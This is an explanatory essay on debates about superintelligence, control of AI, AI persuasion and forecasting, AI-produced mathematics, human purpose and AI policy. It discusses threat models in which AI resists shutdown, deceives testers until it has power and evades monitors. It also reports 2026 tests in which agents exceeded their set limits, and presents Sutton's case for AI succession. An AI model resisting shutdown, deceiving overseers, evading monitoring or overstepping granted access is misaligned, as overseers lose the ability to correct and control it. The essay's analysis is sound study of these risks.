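In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how people could stay in control of machines that surpassed them in intelligence as humans surpass gorillas. He calls this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only where humans let them. Humans are weaker than gorillas and mostly wish them no harm, but they are better at planning, making tools and working together, and they want the land that gorillas live on.

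The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, even making as many paperclips as possible. He also argued that very different aims call for some of the same steps. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants to cure cancer can both do more with extra money and computing power, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. An AI could therefore resist people without hating or fearing them.

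Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that developers couldn't solve this by picking a harmless goal. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, rather than by writing goals into it, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals the system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who ate energy-rich food but produced people who also enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise pursue something only loosely related to helping. They expect a superintelligence of this kind to kill everyone, largely as a side effect of using the planet's matter and energy for its own ends.

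The argument combines several kinds of claim, and evidence can settle only some of them.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Intelligence gave humans their power over other species | Empirical, about the past |
| AI can become far more intelligent than people | Empirical, about the future |
| High intelligence can go with almost any goal | Philosophical |
| Most goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off | Mostly logical, for an agent that plans ahead |
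| Real AI systems will have lasting goals and plan to achieve them | Empirical |
| Developers can't reliably choose those goals | Empirical |
| People couldn't stop a system that opposed them | Empirical, but hard to test safely |

The philosophical and logical claims are fairly strong, but they provide little evidence about any actual machine. Chess programs beat every human player, but they have never tried to get hold of more computers, because they only choose moves.

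The claim that machines would resist being switched off has an exception, which Russell and his colleagues worked out in a 2017 paper. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case is true and can stop a bad plan, letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot whose goal is to do what its owner wants, but which is uncertain what that is, therefore does best by leaving its off switch in the owner's hands. The benefit disappears if the robot is certain about its goal, or if its goal doesn't depend on what the owner wants. Russell proposes building machines with this kind of uncertainty, though no one has shown how to do so reliably in systems trained like today's.

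### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between species. They consider intelligence too poorly defined to rank animals and machines on one scale, and they think power, the ability to change one's environment, is the property that matters. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as people before farming, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge, technology and large organisations such as governments.

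AI is one more technology that people can use in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI, so they call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For this to end in a loss of control, capable systems would have to gain power and then use it against people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that those who fear superintelligence have little hope of keeping power from such systems, so they rely on alignment, which means getting a system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful about alignment and more hopeful about withholding power. They expect organisations to let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. For example, if a robot told to get paperclips from a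 shop as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor also argues that even capable systems need people and institutions to make certain choices before they can wield power in the real world.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people could keep control in many ways besides alignment. Having a person approve every action isn't a good one, because the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer a mix of methods, some borrowed from older fields such as computer security and some from AI safety research:

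- Auditors check a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit.
- It gets access only to the data and tools that its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.
- Simpler, more reliable AI systems watch over more capable ones.

A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine the system's internals and use other AI to detect the deception.

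"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could determine whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact that year.

### Where the reply is weak

The history of technology shows that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Intelligence is still necessary, since no gorilla could have built a power station, however long it had. But people also needed many thousands of years to accumulate their knowledge, while an AI system learns much of it in training.

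A larger problem with comparing AI to people with AI is that the comparison assumes the AI cooperates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that a chess player with a strong program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. Such a team is as good as the program only while the program gives honest advice. If the worry is that an AI might work against its users, its abilities can't count as theirs. People could defend themselves with the help of other AI systems, but only if those systems didn't have the same flaw.

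Extending trust gradually works well against the careless robot in the paperclip shop. It works less well against a system that can tell when it is being tested, because the system could pass every early test and still be dangerous later. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires more than occasional deception. The system would have to escape detection by its developers, their monitoring tools and rival AI systems until it was too late to stop it, and nobody has shown that any system could do that.

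The asteroid comparison is also imperfect because YR4's path didn't depend on anything people did, so better measurements could determine it. The risk from AI depends on how developers train future systems and how much access companies give them, so research on current systems can't remove all the uncertainty. In July 2026, Narayanan repeated that recursive self-improvement could overturn the normal technology framework (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026).

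### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that can test part of their reply. They expect AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, at only a few real-world mental tasks. They think people already do many others nearly as well as possible, because the remaining errors are due to chance. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They made this claim particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools.

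An AI that could talk its overseers into anything would have little need to break through their defences. The best evidence on AI's persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

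| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

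AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed. It replied within a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

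In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

None of these results tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Participants give up nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had also already objected to charity tests in their essay, arguing that an earlier evaluation, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, was flawed because people often donate to charity willingly. A £1 donation is an even weaker test of whether AI can get someone to harm their own interests. The human persuaders also worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the study didn't test a team with simple tools.

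But the results do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If skilled people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, an AI's effect shouldn't have been more than one and a half times that of world-class debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that machines are faster but say speed is irrelevant in most areas. But in text conversations, speed seems to have been the main source of AI's advantage.

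The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations in the opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months. To have lasting influence over its overseers, an AI would probably have to keep talking to them, as today's chatbots already do with millions of people.

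### The prediction about forecasting

AI has come closer to disproving the prediction about forecasting. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still beat AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

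On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants spent the summer predicting things such as the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. AI systems took first, second and fifth place, and people took third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

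The Cup results don't fulfil the prediction either. The questions went well beyond geopolitics, the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covered only four months. AI also didn't compete against an organised team of trained forecasters. Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such wins as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The ForecastBench result is a tie, so it doesn't show AI outperforming anyone.

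Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning implies a tie. If chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and the best people are near that limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. If AI keeps pulling ahead over the next year or two, the limit must have been further away than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. There is already some reason to doubt that most people are near it. A 2015 study cited by the Hindustan Times found that the best forecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days.

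AI seems weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI is worse at these than the top human forecasters, though they expect it to improve gradually. This matters for the argument about power because an agent must predict the results of different actions in order to plan.

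The two predictions test only part of the dispute. In the persuasion study, the AI argued for whatever the researchers told it to, so its skill would give power to whoever controls such systems. Nothing in the results suggests that the AI was seeking power for itself. Even if both predictions held, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be wrong, because an AI might gain power through other skills, such as hacking.

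### Agents that exceeded their limits

In several tests in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits people had set for them. People who accept the argument from intelligence to dominance can take this as early evidence that capable agents will seek unauthorised access when it helps with a task. Supporters of the normal technology account can answer that the agents were finishing their assigned tasks, and that better monitoring and tighter access are the usual remedies for such failures. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, is sceptical of the alarm that followed the Hugging Face attack. He says a similar panic has taken over public debate at least once a year since 2023, and blames metaphors about rogue minds.

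The incidents support the claim that agents will sometimes use means their developers didn't approve, but they don't show that any system has a lasting goal of its own. They still pose a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which depends on agents staying within limits of this kind.

### Rivalry between states

A government that fears a rival may lack the patience to withhold power from AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China. One country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they built.

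War becomes more likely partly because countries can't easily judge how capable their rivals' AI is. A government can estimate how many missiles a rival has, but not how good the rival's secret AI systems are, so both sides might go into a war expecting to win. A country might also be quicker to strike in a crisis if it feared that a rival's superintelligence would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even against a superintelligence, but the fear could be dangerous even if he is right.

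Rivalry could also lead governments to give AI power that it would otherwise have to seize. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker nuclear state might let a machine make launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

Whether racing makes sense for a country depends on how likely its leaders think a loss of control is. Suppose careful development gives a country a 50% chance of finishing first and a 2% chance that everyone loses control, while racing raises these to 80% and 10%. Let winning be worth 100, coming second 0, and losing control −V. The expected values are

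careful: 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02V = 49 − 0.02V

racing: 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1V = 72 − 0.1V

Racing is better only if V is below about 288, so leaders who thought losing control would be more than three times as bad as winning would be good should be careful. If they saw no risk of losing control, racing would always look better, at 80 to 50. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government's view of the gorilla problem could affect whether it races. They also leave out the hardest part, that a careful country is still exposed to the risks its rival takes.

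Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about a race. They argue that careless use of AI mostly causes accidents in the country that allows it, so governments have little reason to compete this way. They compare AI with nuclear power, which set off no arms race and met strong public opposition in many countries. When they wrote in 2025, they saw the United States and China competing to build better models, but neither rushing to adopt AI haphazardly.

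That is a reasonable answer for hospitals and power grids. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where rivals would be most likely to set caution aside. Political leaders have also begun to describe the whole field as a contest. At the United Nations in September 2026, according to Sinha, President Trump said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is set on racing to build superintelligence yet, but they warn that the United States could provoke China into doing so.

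## Human purpose, knowledge and moral standing beside more capable machines

Even if people keep control of AI and everyone has a good income without working, machines that surpass humans would change humanity's place in the world. People might stop being the ones who make discoveries, run out of things that need doing, and have to share the moral status they have so far reserved for themselves. The first of these changes has already begun in mathematics.

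### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, roughly eleven for every family published. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can't solve even approximately. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the results. They had asked AI companies to name the model and disclose the prompts and computing behind such work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI published only the computing estimates.

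Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. OpenAI released its model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in as little space as possible, and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. It withheld the third result, a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five physicists were to decide when to release it, and they first wanted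 to be convinced that it was correct.

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread. It states that every zero has real part ½, except those at the negative even numbers. If θ is the upper limit on the zeros' real parts, the best simple estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^θ, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that θ is no more than 7/8, which would limit the error for primes below 10²⁴ to about 10²¹. The full hypothesis cuts the error to about 10¹². Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who said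 a human would have won an "instant Fields Medal" for the 7/8 result.

Mowshowitz reproduces much of the announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to a promising setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the advances starts with a result OpenAI released on 6 October and ends 41 days later. In October, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof.

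A human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may also have been close. He had worked without AI for almost 12 years and released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, considers the draft credible, but Masullo says it isn't fit for submission, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

### What the checks established

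Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. No person could read it all, but Lean's kernel, a small program, can check whether each step follows from a few logical axioms. The kernel could still have a bug, or the code could prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of standard mathematics, certified the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rely only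 on Lean's three standard axioms. The verified results include a generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest versions of the hypothesis. A few repeat checks were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but the completed ones had found no errors.

| Result | What outsiders could check on release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | All the papers, and computer-checkable versions of some |
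| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis | The model's written work |
| Yang-Mills theory | Nothing, because OpenAI withheld the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | The full Lean code, which several programs accepted |

A proof that a computer has checked in Lean doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September, OpenAI published a paper and Lean code for the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but anyone who reads the paper is studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

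The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules come from "a pre-AI era", and he hasn't decided whether Alpöge can win the prize.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

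By December no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, was more critical. He complained that mathematics is about why something is true and that this proof doesn't explain why.

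Twenty-five Fields Medal winners had made a general version of this objection in September, in a letter covered by The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). They called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians valued famous problems partly because solving them required new ideas that were useful elsewhere. If a machine solves one but leaves those ideas buried in millions of lines of code, mathematicians get the theorem without what they mainly wanted from it.

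In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results, but he says universities and journals have long rewarded results.

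Nguyen's comparison is imperfect because the people who classified the groups understood their own parts of the proof, so a puzzled colleague could ask them. Alpöge can explain the plan of his proof, but he admits he released it before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. Conrad called that "completely outrageous".

But the proof may soon become easier to study. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a report that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 40 lines a page, that cuts it from 435,000 pages to 1,900, which a team of specialists could work through. If AI also learns to explain its proofs well, people could understand more mathematics than ever while discovering less of it themselves.

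Training new mathematicians might become harder. Doctoral students learn to do research by solving a new problem that isn't too difficult. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medal winner, thinks AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher during 2026. Supervisors may soon struggle to find a suitable problem that a machine couldn't solve first.

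### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess players have lived with stronger machines since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the best programs are rated above 3,600 on separate lists. If the two scales were comparable, the Elo formula would predict that a player rated 700 points below a program would score less than two points in a hundred games against it.

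People kept playing chess, evidently not put off by knowing that a phone could beat them. Chess.com, the largest chess website, reached 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Those figures count accounts, not active players, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many beginners.

Players also learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then improved after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and players tried more new moves. This supports the hope that mathematicians will learn from machine proofs. But Lee retired in 2019, saying that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat.

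Chess is a poor guide to whether mathematicians will keep their jobs. Spectators want human players, but universities and governments pay mathematicians partly for results, which a machine could supply. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) says that nobody would have stayed in the profession without enjoying the process. Chess suggests that this enjoyment can survive, though more people might have to do mathematics in their spare time.

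### Whether leisure would keep its point

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if technology could meet every practical need. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs and people fill their time with hobbies, learning and family life, from deep redundancy, in which those activities lose their point too.

With advanced enough technology, people could still exercise, study and raise their children, but they might know that their effort achieved nothing they couldn't get more easily another way. A drug might one day give people the same health they now get from running. A device in the brain might give someone knowledge of a language without study. A robot might even raise children better than their parents could.

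Bostrom doesn't conclude that life would be empty, because people could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also set goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Other purposes might survive because they depend on who does the work. A robot might read a bedtime story better than a father, but his child may still want him to read it.

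In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its disappearance. But he worries that automation will also cut them off from achievements in science and other areas where they now make a difference. His preferred answer is a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits, which needn't take place on a computer. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

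Danaher answers the usual objection that games are trivial by arguing that the skill, friendships and moral choices they involve are real even when the goal is invented. This is convincing for a chess player, who never expected the game to help anyone, but less so for a doctor whose satisfaction came from curing patients, since a game of medicine without sick people would leave out the part she cared about. Bostrom and Danaher both offer substitutes for useful work, and whether those are enough depends on how much a person needs to be useful.

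Deep redundancy would also require technology far beyond today's. For the foreseeable future, a more practical question is how people fare without jobs.

### How people fare without work

Unemployed people are usually less happy than employed people, and lost income explains only part of the difference. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of work from that of income in an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had few other ways to earn money or spend their time. Some participants got paid work and others got a similar amount of money without work. The paid work improved wellbeing considerably more than the money alone, and about two thirds of the workers said they would work another week without pay.

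Social expectations may be one reason unemployment hurts. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed long-term unemployed people in Germany as they reached retirement. Their daily lives and incomes hardly changed, yet they became more satisfied once society no longer expected them to have a job. If hardly anyone worked, being without work might therefore hurt much less than it does now.

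A small amount of work may provide most of the psychological benefit of a full-time job. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) analyzed survey data on more than 70,000 British residents and found that about eight hours of paid work a week was associated with the same gain in mental health as full-time work. A society could perhaps share out the remaining work in this way. However, people's hours were not assigned at random, so the association may not be causal, and the benefit may depend on the work being necessary.

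People seem to benefit from extra money when it doesn't come with unemployment. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported in 2020 that Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their lives more than a decade after winning. But most winners kept working, and they lived among people who worked. None of this research covered a whole society in which human work was unnecessary.

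### If some AI systems have interests that count

People often justify giving human interests priority over those of other animals by pointing to human reason and language. But if such abilities determine moral rank, machines that were better at both would rank above people.

Many philosophers think moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Nobody knows whether any AI system has it. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AI systems may realistically have morally important interests in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for such interests. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in 2025 that developers should instead avoid building AI that merely seems conscious, because people would start campaigning for its rights.

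An AI could have interests that count without ranking above a person, but large numbers of such AIs could still change humanity's position. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2021 that digital minds could multiply much faster than people. If there were 10 million of them and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber 8 billion people in less than ten years. Even if each counted for only a hundredth as much as a person, their combined interests would outweigh humanity's less than seven years after that.

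A society could protect AI systems from suffering without giving them political power, much as young children have rights but can't vote. Withholding that power would be harder to justify for a system with the judgment of a capable adult. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza recommend not building AI whose moral status is unclear, because people would risk either mistreating beings that matter or making sacrifices for things that don't.

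### Welcoming or rejecting successors

Some people think that AI should eventually take over from humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, says that people should prepare for "succession" instead of resisting it. He argues that humanity has no common government that could stop AI, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and then go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain power. He suggests that people could see the machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

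Sutton's steps are mostly predictions. Even if they are right, they don't show that succession would be good, any more than the certainty of death shows that people should welcome it. They also include little about what the successors would be like. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a possible future full of technological marvels but with no conscious beings to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Anyone hoping for worthy successors would first need to know that the machines can have experiences.

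Others would object even if the successors were conscious and kind. Clark, in *Import AI 463*, summarises an essay by the science fiction writer Fernando Borretti, who mourns the loss of human autonomy. Borretti thinks machines could look after people perfectly and still be their masters, because people would have given up control over the future. People who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether that matters more than comfort, because the answer depends on their values.

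The Catholic Church rejects the idea that greater ability could give machines a higher rank than people. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025 on AI and human intelligence, bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image. A person's worth therefore doesn't depend on skill or achievement, and a newborn baby is worth as much as a mathematician. The document also objects to defining intelligence by the tasks a system can perform, because human thought involves a body, relationships and a search for truth. The pope has since issued an encyclical on AI, and Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic has consulted religious leaders about it.

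People who don't share the Church's beliefs can accept part of this account. Human rights law also gives everyone the same basic rights regardless of ability, so people keep those rights even if machines become more capable than they are. But the secular version needs another reason to deny machines moral standing. If moral standing doesn't depend on a being's abilities, an AI's mathematical skill is irrelevant, but the possibility that it can suffer is still relevant.

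### What the public and experts expect

If people's worth doesn't depend on their abilities, it would survive a decline in those abilities. Many Americans expect such a decline. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults about how AI would affect several human abilities.

| Ability | AI will make it worse | AI will make it better |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% |
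| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% |

Elon University put similar questions to about 300 technology experts for *Being Human in 2035* (2025). They expected mostly negative effects on nine of twelve human traits, including empathy, deep thinking and a sense of purpose. They were more positive about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The experts and the public disagree about creativity, but both worry about how people will relate to one another. The Elon experts volunteered and were not a representative sample, and both surveys measured expectations rather than actual changes.

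## What each description of AI is used to argue for

People's views on what governments and companies should do about AI depend heavily on what they think AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a normal technology. People who expect superintelligence treat it as closer to a new species that might escape human control. A third group compares AI to markets and bureaucracies and calls it a social technology.

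| Description | What it draws attention to | What it tends to hide | Policy that people use it to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | How organisations adopt AI, and how people misuse it | Harm that arrives faster than institutions can adapt | Resilience and wide access |
| Superintelligence or separate species | Control of machines more capable than people | Who owns AI now, and whom it already harms | Limits, pauses or a treaty |
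| Social technology | What a system leaves out, and who gains from that | Machines that act on their own for long periods | Scrutiny of who gains power |

### The case for resilience and wide access

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists measures they think would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government and setting up early warning systems. They also favour open releases of AI models, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these three measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

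They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can get powerful AI. Governments could impose these limits by licensing developers, controlling chip exports or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Kapoor and Narayanan object, among other things, that a government trying to keep dangerous AI abilities scarce would have to make enforcement increasingly harsh. Nuclear nonproliferation is at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, that AI has no equivalent. The methods are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The government would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers could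 publish.

Restricting advanced AI to a few companies would also concentrate the risk. If most software relied on a few AI models, a flaw in one could affect everything built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows. A single leak or a cheaper training method could make such models widely available, and a society that had relied on restriction would have few other defences. Only researchers inside those companies would have the access needed to study the models' safety.

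Narayanan and Kapoor even think that restriction could help create the superintelligence it is meant to prevent. A developer who doesn't trust users may train the AI to make safety decisions itself and give it private data, such as a user's search history, so it can judge the user's intentions. This gives the AI more autonomy and access, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by power.

They also object on principle, because they think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. As a warning, they describe how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

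Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have found far more software flaws than people could. Anyone could use these tools, but defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, when 15-year-olds brought down major websites, and that AI puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk today. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

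The weakness of their plan is political, because resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. They concede that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this. If a resilience programme never starts, a restriction that gains six months could be more useful.

### What waiting would cost if AI isn't normal

Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI, then asks what would follow if it were wrong. If AI began to improve itself, he writes, it could quickly develop abilities that strained the economy, the law and even systems of government. Cars changed the world too, he says, but they didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. He adds that the first country to have self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals.

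On this view, failing to restrict AI when necessary is harder to undo than restricting it unnecessarily. A government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, as the United States did with encryption, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course, which might be too late after such a release. They reply that restrictions are also hard to reverse, because AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so the powers a government acquired to control it could become permanent.

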